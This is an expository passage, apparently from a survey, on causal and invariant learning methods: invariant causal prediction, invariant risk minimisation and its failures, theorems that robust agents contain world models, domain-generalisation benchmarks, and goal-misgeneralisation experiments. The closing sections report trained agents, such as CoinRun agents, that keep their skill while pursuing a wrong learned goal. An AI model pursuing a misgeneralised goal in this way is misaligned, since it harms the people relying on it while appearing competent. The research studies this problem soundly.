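So far the forecaster has known the equations. Peters and colleagues' method, invariant causal prediction, instead infers causes from relationships that stay the same across environments. It takes data from several environments and tests, for every subset of the variables, whether the best prediction from that subset has the same coefficients and error distribution in every environment. It then returns the variables that all the passing subsets have in common.

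The river example now has two environments. In environment A, the rainfall has variance 1 and v is 0.25, as before. In environment B, the rainfall has variance 4 and v is 0.5.

| Variables used | Best prediction in A (error) | Best prediction in B (error) | Same in both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 (2.00) | 0 (5.00) | No |
| X₁ | 1·X₁ (1.00) | 1·X₁ (1.00) | Yes |
| X₂ | 0.89·X₂ (0.22) | 0.91·X₂ (0.45) | No |
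| X₁ and X₂ | 0.20·X₁ + 0.80·X₂ (0.20) | 0.33·X₁ + 0.67·X₂ (0.33) | No |

Only the rainfall passes, even though both subsets that include the gauge predict better in each environment. The analyst doesn't need to know which equations changed, as long as the equation for Y stayed the same.

The method depends on the right variables having changed between environments, and if the environments are identical, its test can't tell a cause from a cue. If only the gauge had changed, the river level would have had a variance of 2 in both environments, and predicting from no variables at all would also have passed. The empty subset and the rainfall subset share no variables, so the method would have returned no causes. Peters and colleagues designed the method to be cautious, so the variables it returns are real causes with high probability, but it may return few or none.

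The method is also hard to use in practice because it searches over subsets of variables, and twenty variables have more than a million subsets. It needs variables that could plausibly be causes, which rules out the pixels of a photograph, since no single pixel causes an animal to be a cow.

*Model-Invariant State Abstractions for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Tomar, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) applies invariant causal prediction to reinforcement learning by treating each policy as an environment. The agent learns a separate rule for each variable in the next state, using only that variable's causal parents. If each of three variables depends only on its own previous value, the agent can use these rules to make predictions for combinations of values it has never seen, which a learner that treats every combination as a new case cannot do.

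Their guarantee assumes that the training data give enough weight to every situation and action that some policy could reach. Data from an agent whose habits have narrowed its experience, as in policy confounding, do not meet that condition. Changing the policy also does not affect the lamp. Under every policy the robot might follow, the push and the lamp predict the hatch as well as the push and the button do, so both pairs pass the test.

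### Invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky and colleagues wanted a version that works on images, where nobody has listed the candidate causes. Their example is a network that uses grass and sand to tell cows from camels. Suppose 80 per cent of the cows in one set of photographs stand on grass, and 90 per cent in a set from another country. The difference suggests that the link between cows and grass is spurious. The usual practice of pooling and shuffling all the photographs destroys that evidence.

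Their objective divides a predictor into a representation Φ, which turns an image into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into an answer. With Rₑ as the average error in environment e, invariant risk minimisation means

minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w ∘ Φ), where w must be the best classifier on top of Φ in every training environment

A representation that includes the grass violates the condition. The best classifier for the second country would give grass more weight than the best one for the first, so no single w can be best in both.

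Solving this exactly would require a fresh optimisation for every candidate representation. The practical version therefore fixes w at the number 1 and adds a penalty:

minimise Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ · (dRₑ(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)² ]

The derivative shows whether scaling all the predictions up or down would reduce the error in environment e, and λ sets the penalty's weight. For the trained river predictor, the derivative is 2(0.64v − 0.16), which is zero in environment A but 0.32 in environment B, so the penalty is positive. For a predictor that uses only X₁, the derivative is zero in both environments.

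The best-known test uses the coloured digits on which Pezeshki and colleagues later tried their remedy for gradient starvation. The images in which colour matches the label 80 per cent of the time form one training environment, and those with a 90 per cent match form the other. In the test, colour again usually points to the wrong label. These are average accuracies over ten runs:

| Training method | Training environments | Test environment |
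|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on the pooled images | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

Invariant risk minimisation lowered training accuracy by about 17 points but raised test accuracy by about 50. Its test accuracy came within about six points of that of a network trained on images without colour, although its training did not specify that colour was the false cue.

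### How the method can fail

The river example shows that the penalty can miss a false cue. The predictor 0.077·X₁ + 0.857·X₂ relies almost entirely on the gauge, yet its derivative is zero in both environments of the earlier table, because the effect of the more variable rain exactly offsets that of the worse gauge. Its errors are 0.21 and 0.40, compared with 1 in both environments for the causal predictor, so it scores better on the objective. If v rises to 25 and the rainfall varies as in environment A, its error is 18.4. A third environment with different values for the two variances would normally rule this predictor out.

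Arjovsky and colleagues proved that, in linear problems, invariant risk minimization finds the relations that hold in every environment, given enough training environments that differ in enough ways. The number required grows with the number of input variables, though two were often enough in their experiments. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) gives an exact threshold for a linear classification model in which some features have a fixed relation to the label and others, the environmental features, have a relation that varies between environments. In this model, the ideal invariant predictor is the best solution to the objective if and only if there are more training environments than environmental features.

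Their proof shows why. Let μₑ be the list of average values that the environmental features take in environment e when the label is positive (for negative labels the signs reverse), and let σₑ² be the variance of their noise. An analyst looks for one weighted combination p of those features such that

p · μₑ = σₑ² · c

in every environment, with the same constant c. This is one equation per environment with one unknown per feature, so it normally has a solution when the features are at least as numerous as the environments. The best weight to put on the combined feature is then 2c everywhere. A mixture of false cues thus satisfies the invariance condition, and since it also carries information about the label, using it lowers the training error. Photographs from two or three countries could differ in ground colour, light, season and camera, which is already more features than environments.

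For non-linear predictors, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a worse case. Their representation outputs only the invariant features for examples close to the training environments and all features for examples further away. Almost all the training data fall in the first region, so the penalty is tiny, and it shrinks exponentially as the number of environmental features grows. Almost all examples from a sufficiently different test environment fall in the second region, where the predictor behaves like one produced by ordinary training. If the false cues reverse in that environment, it gets nearly every answer wrong. Avoiding this would require training environments that roughly cover the space of possible environments, but then ordinary training would probably do just as well. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that such a predictor exists and comes close to satisfying the objective, but not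 how often training would find it, which depends on the learner's inductive bias.

Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, reduced the coloured digits to two bits, one for the shape and one for the colour. With the proportions from the original test, the practical version finds the invariant predictor. They then made the shape the better clue, correct 90 per cent of the time, and let the colour match 80 and 75 per cent of the time in the two training environments. The table shows the loss, half the mean squared error, on labels of +1 and −1:

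| How often colour matches the label | Ordinary training | Exact objective | Practical version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (training) | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| 75% (training) | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| 10% (test) | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.38 |

The practical version does worse in the test than ordinary training. When shape and colour both indicate +1, it predicts 0.956, although the average label is 0.946 in one training environment and 0.929 in the other. When shape indicates +1 and colour −1, it predicts 0.294, although the averages are 0.385 and 0.5. The first prediction is too high and the second too low, but these errors cancel when all predictions are scaled together, and the penalty measures only the effect of such scaling. Kamath and colleagues prove that the failure can persist even with infinitely many training environments and unlimited data. In this example, all three predictors still choose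 the same label for every image and differ only in confidence.

*Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (Vuong, Vo and colleagues, 2025) describes a different risk, that a learner pushed towards invariance may discard useful causal information. The paper shows that to work in new environments, a predictor must be optimal in every training environment and its features must keep all the information about the causal factor, but meeting both conditions doesn't guarantee success. The conditions that would guarantee it, such as training environments that cover every combination of cause and cue, are impossible to verify with only a few environments. The analysis also assumes that the training data cover every value of the cause. The river example doesn't need this assumption because its equations are linear, so a forecaster who has seen only moderate rain can extend the line to heavy rain. There is no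 such guarantee for a neural network. These proofs are consistent with the mixed record of invariance methods on real datasets.

### Must a robust agent have a causal model?

Invariant prediction protects a learner by ignoring the gauge, but this discards useful information whenever the gauge works. The forecaster in the last column of the river table does better by trusting the gauge exactly as much as its current accuracy warrants. To do this under any change in conditions, the forecaster has to know how the variables affect one another. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that this requirement holds quite generally.

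Their theorem concerns an agent that makes a decision to maximise some utility and knows which intervention has occurred. Its regret is the difference between the expected utility of the best policy for that environment and the expected utility of its own. Suppose the regret is at most δ under every mixture of local interventions. A local intervention changes a variable by a rule that looks only at the variable's own value, for instance by fixing it or shifting it by a constant. A mixture carries out one intervention with probability q and another with probability 1 − q. Then an observer who knows the agent's policy for every mixture can reconstruct an approximate causal model of everything that affects the utility, both the arrows and the probabilities:

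|P′(vᵢ | paᵢ) − P(vᵢ | paᵢ)| ≤ γ(δ)

Here P is the true probability that a variable takes the value vᵢ when its parents have the values paᵢ, and P′ is the reconstructed one. The error γ is zero when δ is zero and grows in proportion to δ when δ is small. Richens and Everitt also prove a converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find low-regret policies for all such changes.

The barometer example illustrates the proof. A forecaster bets on "storm" or "no storm" and wins 1 for a correct bet. An observer wants to know p, the probability of a storm when someone forces the air pressure down, but sees only the forecaster's bets. The observer tells the forecaster that someone will force the pressure down and, with probability 1 − q, will also prevent any storm. The chance of a storm is then qp, so an ideal forecaster bets on a storm when qp is above one half and against it when qp is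 below. If the forecaster's bet switches at q = 0.625, then p must be 0.5/0.625 = 0.8.

The observer repeats this with the pressure forced up and finds a different probability, which shows that pressure affects storms. The probability is the same whether the mercury is forced up or down, so the mercury does not affect storms. In the full proof, the observer fixes all the variables except one, repeats this for each variable in turn, and so recovers each variable's direct causes.

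If the forecaster is not optimal, the observer can estimate p less precisely. With a regret of up to 0.1, the switch could come anywhere between q = 0.5625 and q = 0.6875, and the observer's estimate of p could be anything from 0.73 to 0.89. The reconstruction may then miss weak causal links.

The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The decision does not affect the variables that determine the utility. Betting on the weather qualifies, but steering a robot does not. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such cases, since the assumption mainly simplifies the proof.
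- The best decision depends on the state of the environment. An agent with one action that is always best would not need to learn anything.
- The observer knows the utility function, and the list of variables includes all common causes.
- The environment is not a finely tuned exception. For example, a variable that changes only the spread of the payoffs and not their average may leave no trace in the agent's decisions.
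- The agent copes with interventions on every relevant variable, including variables it never observes.

The last assumption is by far the most demanding, and it limits what the theorem implies about ordinary agents. An agent that copes with only a few kinds of change need not have a full causal model. Richens and Everitt expect that an observer could still recover some causal knowledge from such an agent, but they leave smaller sets of changes to future work. Coping with a narrow set may require little causal knowledge. In the river example, if v only varies between 0.25 and 1, a predictor with fixed weights 0.2 and 0.8 is never more than 0.18 worse than the best predictor, while the causal predictor is up to 0.8 worse.

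Here, "learned a causal model" means that the agent's policies, taken over all the interventions, contain the same information as a causal model. The theorem does not establish whether the agent's network stores that information in a recognisable form or works through it step by step.

This does not imply that reward training will produce such an agent. Richens and Everitt point out that no agent can learn a causal model if its training data do not determine one. Someone with unlimited paired records of the river level and the gauge reading, but no other knowledge, generally could not tell which causes the other. No learning procedure could guarantee good decisions under interventions on both from those records alone.

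### World models in general agents

The 2024 theorem excludes agents that change the world they act in, as reinforcement-learning agents usually do. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for these agents. "World model" has several uses, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes, but Richens and colleagues use it to mean an estimate of the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′.

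In place of robustness to interventions, they assume that the agent can pursue many different goals, including sequences of up to n sub-goals. For each goal, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible. An observer can then estimate every transition probability P from the agent's choices, with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof again uses the point where the agent's choice switches. Suppose a robot's step onto a slippery ledge succeeds with an unknown probability. The observer gives the robot a choice of two goals for its next 100 attempts: turn left first and then succeed at most k times, or turn right first and then succeed more than k times. The robot's first turn shows which outcome is more likely. If the robot switches from right to left at about k = 70 as k increases, the probability of success is about 0.7.

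Longer sequences of sub-goals require a more accurate model. With n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error bound is about 0.075 for a transition that happens half the time. For a transition that happens one time in a thousand, the bound is about 0.005, nearly five times the probability, so a capable agent can be badly wrong about rare events. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can be perfect at single-step goals while its policy reveals nothing about the transition probabilities.

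Their first theorem covers agents that see the full state and choose their actions without randomness. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both restrictions and shows that a much smaller collection of goals is enough, so less capable agents must contain a world model too. For agents that randomise, the observer's estimate is less accurate, and δ must be below one half.

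These results do not guarantee that an agent can tell a false cue from a cause. A transition probability describes what follows from the agent's own actions, and the proofs assume that the agent can get from any state to any other. A robot without an arm cannot put the lamp above the empty site. It could therefore satisfy the 2025 theorem in every state it can reach, with an excellent model of where its wheels will take it and when the hatch will open, and still have no information about whether the hatch depends on the lamp or the button.

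## Benchmark tests of causal and invariant methods

In theory, a causal predictor does better than an ordinary one when false cues change a lot and the causal relation stays the same. Benchmarks test how often it does better in practice. Researchers take data from several domains, such as different groups of patients or different styles of picture, train a predictor on some domains and measure its accuracy on another. They usually compare causal methods with ordinary training, which pools the training data and minimises the average error. On most datasets with natural shifts, ordinary training has done about as well as the causal methods, or better.

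### Image datasets and equal tuning

By 2020, researchers had published more than thirty methods for coping with new domains, but they had tested them with different networks and different ways of choosing settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared nine methods, including ordinary training and invariant risk minimisation, on seven image datasets. They gave every method the same networks and the same number of attempts to find good settings, such as the weight of the invariance penalty. They ran the study three times and trained 45,900 networks in all.

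Ordinary training averaged 67.0 per cent accuracy on unseen domains. The best of the other eight methods reached 67.2 per cent, and invariant risk minimisation reached 66.0 per cent. On four datasets, ordinary training also beat the best results in the earlier literature. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute this mainly to a larger network, careful tuning, and random cropping and recolouring of the training images.

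The coloured digits, on which invariant risk minimisation had originally done so well, show how much depends on the choice of settings. These accuracies are averages over the domains, each serving in turn as the test:

| Data for choosing the settings | Coloured digits: ordinary training | Coloured digits: invariant risk minimisation | All seven datasets: ordinary training | All seven datasets: invariant risk minimisation |
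|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training domains | 52.0% | 51.8% | 67.0% | 66.0% |
| One training domain held out | 34.2% | 36.3% | 63.8% | 62.9% |
| Test domain | 58.5% | 70.2% | 68.9% | 69.2% |

The invariance penalty brought no benefit when the researchers chose settings by accuracy in the training domains. Colour is the better predictor in those domains, so choosing settings this way favours ones that let the network use colour. The penalty gained almost 12 points when the researchers chose settings by accuracy in the test domain, which a real user could not do. The method can suppress a false cue, but its user needs to know in advance that the cue will fail.

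Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also point out that the coloured digits differ from the other six datasets, in which a new domain changes how the pictures look but probably not how they relate to their labels. The seven-dataset average is therefore weak evidence about cues that reverse. Some later papers on causally motivated methods report better results on the same collection. One of them, *A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), describes a network that processes an image's object and style in largely separate branches and also trains on artificial changes of style.

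### Causal features in tabular data

In a table of survey answers or medical records, each column is a candidate cause, so researchers can test causal features directly. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, did this for 16 classification tasks, including predicting income, unemployment, diabetes and death in hospital. They sorted the features of each task by consulting published research and a medical practitioner.

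The diabetes task had 25 features, and its domains were groups of people of different race. Education, former smoking, sex and marital status counted as causal, because they almost certainly affected diabetes and it was hard to argue that diabetes affected them. A wider set of 17 "arguably causal" features added obesity, diet, exercise and other possible causes, including some that diabetes could also affect. Six features, such as high blood pressure and heart disease, were "anti-causal", meaning they were probably effects of diabetes.

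Nastl and Hardt trained about 42,000 models on the different feature sets. In all 16 tasks, models with every feature had the highest accuracy both inside and outside the training domain, within statistical error. The arguably causal set came second and the strictly causal set last. In seven tasks, models limited to the causal features did little more than give the more common answer every time. The drop in accuracy when the domain changed was clearly smaller for these causal models in only one task, predicting hospital mortality, where they always predicted the majority outcome.

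Adding anti-causal features (effects of the target) to the causal features improved accuracy outside the training domain in all five tasks. On their own, the anti-causal features did no better than a constant guess inside the training domain, and in two tasks they did extremely badly outside it. These results are the hardest to reconcile with a simple reading of the theory, because an effect can become an unreliable cue when conditions change.

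Methods designed to find causal or invariant relationships did not help either. Invariant risk minimisation and four related methods never outperformed ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features in the eight tasks that had enough domains to test them. Invariant causal prediction identified a cause in only one of the six tasks where Nastl and Hardt applied it. Another causal discovery algorithm classified the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, though it is more plausibly a result.

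Nastl and Hardt think that the theory's assumptions seldom hold in such data, and that their results therefore do not contradict it. One explanation they offer is that the domains may contain the same kinds of people in different proportions. If people with the same recorded features are equally likely to have diabetes in every domain, the best classifier for one domain is also best for the others, and discarding features can only lose information.

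### The size of the shift

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, reply that the benchmark shifts were too mild to make non-causal features unreliable. They re-examined three of the datasets in which all-feature models had the largest advantage. Many of the non-causal features kept almost the same relation to the outcome in the new domain, so they remained useful for prediction.

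They also simulated a stronger shift, with data from the equation

y = a·x + s·(b·r) + noise of variance 1

where x is the causal feature and r a list of other features. In training s is 1, and in the test it is either 1 or −1. If x and r are unrelated and b·r has variance 1, a model with all features has an error of 1 when nothing changes and 5 when s reverses. A model that uses x alone has an error of 2 both times. This reproduces their finding that the causal model wins only after the reversal. However, the equation makes y depend on r, so r is formally another cause, whose effect changes sign. The simulation shows that unstable features are dangerous, which is not quite the same as showing that non-causal ones are.

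In *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) calculate how large a shift must be in an example with two causes of a disease and two symptoms. One symptom stays reliable, while the other shifts by t times the standard deviation of its noise.

| Features in the model | Error in the new domain |
|---|---|
| Both causes | 1 |
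| Both causes and the reliable symptom | 1/2 |
| Everything | 1/3 + t²/9 |

The model that uses all the features beats the middle model until the shift t reaches about 1.2, and beats the model that uses only the causes until t reaches about 2.4. Above about 1.2, the middle model is best, and it includes a feature that is not a cause. A relation is useful for prediction in a new domain if it is stable there, and being causal is only one reason to expect stability.

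When a false cue reverses, a model trained in the ordinary way can do worse than guessing, as happened on the coloured digits. In a similar simulation in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), such a model's accuracy fell to 14 per cent. In *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (2024), Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo conclude that a benchmark is suitable for testing causal methods only if its spurious correlations reverse or become much weaker. In benchmarks with such a reversal, they found no strong positive correlation between accuracy inside and outside the training domain.

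This reply successfully defends the theory, and Nastl and Hardt's own simulations also show that causal features do better only under a strong shift. It gives weaker support to the practical advice to prefer causal features, because Nastl and Hardt's 16 tasks used natural differences between groups, and a person deploying a predictor on similar data would more often meet a mild shift than a reversal.

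### Missing causes and disputed labels

Machlanski and colleagues also question how the features were sorted. Several supposed causes were among the features whose relation to the outcome changed most, including place of birth and race in the income task and age in the public health insurance task. A true and complete set of causes should have had a stable relation to the outcome, so either the labels were wrong or important causes were missing.

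Mistakes in labelling features as causal probably do not explain the result. Nastl and Hardt removed causal features one at a time, added single features to the arguably causal set, and tried 500 random subsets of the features in each task. No random subset was significantly better than the full set, except for outliers in a task about whether a student would answer a question correctly. In that task, leaving out the skill that the question tested improved accuracy in the new domain, even though the skill is almost certainly a real cause. These checks are less convincing for the two intensive-care tasks, which had 7,491 features, only five of them on the causal list. With that many features, 500 subsets are a tiny sample of the possible ones.

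Missing causes are a more serious objection. *When Shift Happens* (2025) attributes the success of ordinary training to hidden confounders whose distribution differs between domains. Suppose nobody has recorded people's wealth, which affects both their diet and their health:

```
wealth  <-  noise of variance 1                 (not recorded)
diet    <-  wealth + noise of variance 1
cars    <-  wealth + noise of variance 0.25
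health  <-  diet + wealth + noise
```

Owning a car doesn't affect health in this example, but it indicates wealth. If average wealth is higher by t in a new domain, the best predictor based on diet alone underestimates health there by t/2 on average. Adding car ownership reduces the error to t/6. Car ownership makes the predictor more robust because it is a proxy for wealth, the cause missing from the predictor.

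Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, in *When Shifts Happen*, a 2026 presentation of this work, compared feature sets sorted in Nastl and Hardt's way. These are accuracies outside the training domain:

| Training method | Causal | Arguably causal | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted decision trees | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Ordinary neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |

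For the first two methods, nearly all the gain came from adding the arguably causal features. The neural network did slightly worse with all the features than with just the causal and arguably causal ones, and two other methods showed the same pattern as the neural network. The strictly causal set may therefore have performed poorly largely because cautious sorting left out real causes. Its poor performance is weaker evidence that clearly non-causal features help.

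A cause can also be present but badly measured. In *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020) analyse a model in which a cause x₁ and a non-causal feature x₂ share a confounder. With perfect measurement, an ordinary linear predictor gives x₂ no weight. If every effect in the model has strength 1 and every noise term has variance 1, adding measurement noise of variance 1 to x₁ lowers its weight from 1 to 0.6 and raises the weight of x₂ from 0 to 0.2. The predictor now relies partly on the non-causal feature because this improves its predictions in the training domain.

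They also tested causal features in text, using people's judgements of which words determine a label. A simple classifier trained on film reviews scored 87.8 per cent on new film reviews and 79.9 per cent on Yelp reviews of businesses. Replacing the words that carried the sentiment with random ones lowered its accuracy by about 11 per cent on films and 28.7 per cent on Yelp. Replacing the other, non-causal words lowered accuracy by about 10 per cent on films but raised it slightly, by 1.5 per cent, on Yelp. In a second task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, replacing the non-causal words lowered accuracy in new domains by 2.3 to 5.5 per cent.

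For *The Causal Chambers* (2024), Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann built two computer-controlled physical devices in which researchers can manipulate and measure many variables. They also supplied a causal model of each device and checked it by experiment, so a benchmark built on the devices does not have to rely on expert opinion about what causes what.

### Average and worst-case accuracy

According to the theory, a causal predictor has the smallest worst-case error, which average accuracy does not measure. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) notes that a high average can hide unacceptable results for particular subgroups. The method in *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022), which is built on causal diagrams, was only competitive on average but was more accurate in the worst domain than every method it was compared with. Nastl and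 Hardt measured only one shift per task, so their results can't settle the worst-case claim.

*Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) tested methods on three datasets in which false cues dominate, giving each method a few unlabelled images from the test domain. Most existing methods did poorly, and some did worse than ordinary training. A new method, which trains against a range of plausible test conditions, beat ordinary training by 38.9 points on birds photographed against misleading backgrounds and by 49.5 on faces, but by only 6.6 on coloured digits. This shows that better training can reduce reliance on false cues even when nobody identifies the causes.

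A benchmark can show whether dropping certain features reduces error under a particular kind of shift, but no finite benchmark can confirm a guarantee about every possible shift. A user with some labelled examples from the new domain can run the same test directly. Kostin and colleagues prove that choosing reliably between two predictors whose errors in that domain differ by Δ takes on the order of 1/Δ examples. A difference of 0.5 takes only a few examples to detect, while a difference of 0.02 takes dozens but also matters less. With fewer than about 1/Δ examples, knowing that one of the two predictors is invariant gives no reliable advantage.

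### Environments that differ only in appearance

Reinforcement learning suits invariant methods better, because researchers can build environments that work the same way but differ in a known respect. A robot washing dishes needs to know where the dishes are and how dirty they are, and new wallpaper doesn't affect either. Zhang, Lyle and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs*, formalise this as a family of environments with the same hidden states, effects of actions and rewards, but different observations. They assume that each observation can come from only one hidden state, so the agent can in principle work out the state from what it sees.

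When the observation is a short list of variables, the method uses invariant causal prediction to find the causes of the reward, then the causes of those causes, and so on. The further steps are necessary because an agent maximises its return, the reward it accumulates over time. In CartPole, a standard task in which a cart balances a pole, position and angle determine the immediate reward, but predicting the return also requires both velocities.

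For images, the network has two parts. The first predicts the reward and, using a model shared by all environments, what happens next. The second captures whatever is specific to an environment, such as the background. A classifier is trained to identify the environment from the first part's output, and training penalises the first part when the classifier succeeds.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method in three ways:

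- In a simulated running cheetah, they trained a predictive model on two background colours and tested it on two others. Its error was lower than that of a single model trained on the pooled data. Invariant risk minimisation improved very slowly and was hard to tune.
- Networks that imitated an expert cheetah from two camera angles made more errors from a new angle, but the errors grew more slowly with the new method than with the alternatives.
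- In a cart-and-pole task, the agent received the true state with a little noise, plus a noiseless copy multiplied by 1 in one training environment and by 2 in the other. In the test the factor was 3. The gap between training and test performance was much smaller than for a standard agent trained on both environments, or for one with an invariance penalty.

Training in the last test favored relying on the copy, because it was the more precise signal. The factor also differed between the training environments, which provided the variation that invariant prediction needs and the lamp room lacks.

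### Training against a shifting confounder

Another approach creates the missing variation artificially. *Seeing is not Believing* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car that meets heavy traffic by day and light traffic at night. Human activity is a hidden confounder that links brightness to traffic. A car that has learned this link may fail on a busy night. Ding, Shi and colleagues therefore aim to maximize the worst-case return over a range of distributions for the confounder, rather than over a range of small random disturbances to the observations.

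The confounder is hidden, so the algorithm approximates changes to it by altering recorded states. It replaces one variable in a state, such as brightness, with the value from another recorded state that differs a lot in brightness but little in everything else. A learned model then predicts the next state and the reward for the altered state. This model contains a graph of which variables affect which, and training penalises every extra arrow in the graph. The agent learns from a mixture of real and altered experience.

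Ding and colleagues built eight driving and robot-arm tasks in which a correlation present in training breaks in the test. In "distraction" tasks, one of the correlated variables is irrelevant to the task. In "composition" tasks both matter, but they occur in new combinations. The comparison included soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm, and six methods meant to be more robust. A score of 1 is what the standard algorithm earned under training conditions, and the table gives scores after the change:

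| Task | Kind of correlation | Standard algorithm | Best of the six other methods | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | Distraction | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| CarType | Distraction | 0.63 | 0.77 | 1.03 |
| Lift | Distraction | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.98 |
| Wipe | Distraction | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.85 |
| Behavior | Composition | 0.13 | 0.16 | 1.02 |
| Crossing | Composition | 0.81 | 0.83 | 1.04 |
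| Stack | Composition | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.77 |
| Door | Composition | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.61 |

The new method also scored at least 0.92 under training conditions, so its robustness came with little loss of performance. Removing the causal graph lowered scores sharply in some tasks, such as Behavior, where the score fell from 1.02 to 0.51. Penalising large weights in the standard algorithm's first layer helped with distractions but not with new combinations.

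These gains are far larger than any in the tabular tests, but Ding and colleagues designed the tasks so that a false correlation would break, and their algorithm trains on just that kind of change. Under large random noise in the Lift task, it did no better than the standard algorithm, scoring 0.44 against 0.46. Swapping variables can also break real causal links, and performance dropped sharply when more than 80 per cent of the training data was altered. The tests used short lists of variables, not camera images. A broader test could use *CausalWorld* (2020), a simulated robot-manipulation benchmark that lets researchers intervene on every variable in the environment to find out which changes an agent can handle.

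The method alone would not solve the lamp room. The algorithm could move the lamp to the empty site in a recorded state, but its model would then have to predict whether a push there opens the hatch, and every real trial is consistent with either answer. Penalising extra arrows favours a model with one cause over a model with two, but does not indicate whether that cause is the button or the lamp.

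## Training experiments with a false cue planted in the task

In many of the benchmarks above, researchers disagreed about which features were causes, and some of the changes between domains were too small to separate causes from cues. An experimenter who builds the training task avoids both problems. They pick a cue that does not affect success, make it accompany success throughout training, and then test the agent where it no longer does. The lamp room has this design, and researchers have run real versions of it with video-game agents and language models.

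### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known case comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Langosco, Koch and colleagues. They modified games from Procgen, a suite with procedurally generated levels, and used PPO to train agents from scratch to play from the pixels on the screen. Training normally covered 100,000 levels and 200 million time steps, so an agent could not succeed by memorising a few routes.

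In CoinRun, a character starts at the left of the level and has to get past enemies and obstacles. The only reward is 10 points for touching a coin. During training, the coin was always next to a wall at the right-hand end of the level. In the test, the researchers put it at a random place that the character could reach. The agents still ran skilfully to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin. Because a running character sometimes hits the coin by accident, the researchers calculated how often an agent that could not see it would miss it. The trained agents missed it less often, so they did not ignore it completely.

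Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and larger shares reduced it further. With 100,000 levels, 2 per cent is 2,000 levels in which running to the end may not earn the reward.

The same researchers built three other tasks:

| Task | Training | Test | What the agents did in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with cheese | Cheese always in the top right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the corner |
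| Maze with a line | Reward for reaching a yellow diagonal line | A red diagonal line and a yellow gem | Went to the gem 89% of the time |
| Keys and chests | Reward for opening chests; twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

In the cheese maze, the researchers also placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner. The agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. A mouse that heads for the corner probably finds nearby cheese without much delay, so these levels do little to discourage the habit. The number of exceptions in training matters less if an agent can follow the cue in them and lose almost no reward.

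The other two tasks are less clear examples of a false cue. The agent trained to reach a yellow line could have learned either "yellow" or "line" as its goal, so its choice of the yellow gem shows an inductive bias, not a mistake. In the task with keys and chests, keys really do open chests. Collecting every key was useful while keys were scarce, and the agent kept doing it when half of them were useless. Some agents even spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the inventory display.

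### Losing the skill or keeping it

An agent in new conditions can lose its skill, so that in CoinRun it might die or get stuck. It can also keep its skill but pursue the wrong goal, which Langosco and colleagues call goal misgeneralisation. They consider this potentially more dangerous, because a capable agent with the wrong goal can do more harm than an incompetent one.

To make the distinction precise, they compare two explanations of an agent's path τ:

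p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)  and  p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)

R ranges over possible goals, d ranges over simple goal-free rules that map observations to actions, and η is the weight given to each goal or rule in advance. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the reward is low but the path is more probable under the first formula than under the second. The researchers checked this on artificial paths in a small grid. The probability of goal-directedness was 0.9999 for paths that led reliably to the goal's old location, and 0.07 for paths that wandered at random until they met a memorised route. The calculation soon becomes impractical as environments get larger.

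A single test seldom shows which goal an agent has learned. The CoinRun agents could have been heading right or heading for the wall where the coin used to be. To tell these apart, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, and the agent went through all 114 times it reached the wall. PPO also trains a "critic", which estimates future reward and guides the training of the policy. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. From the same rewards, the policy had learned to move right and the critic had learned to value being near the wall.

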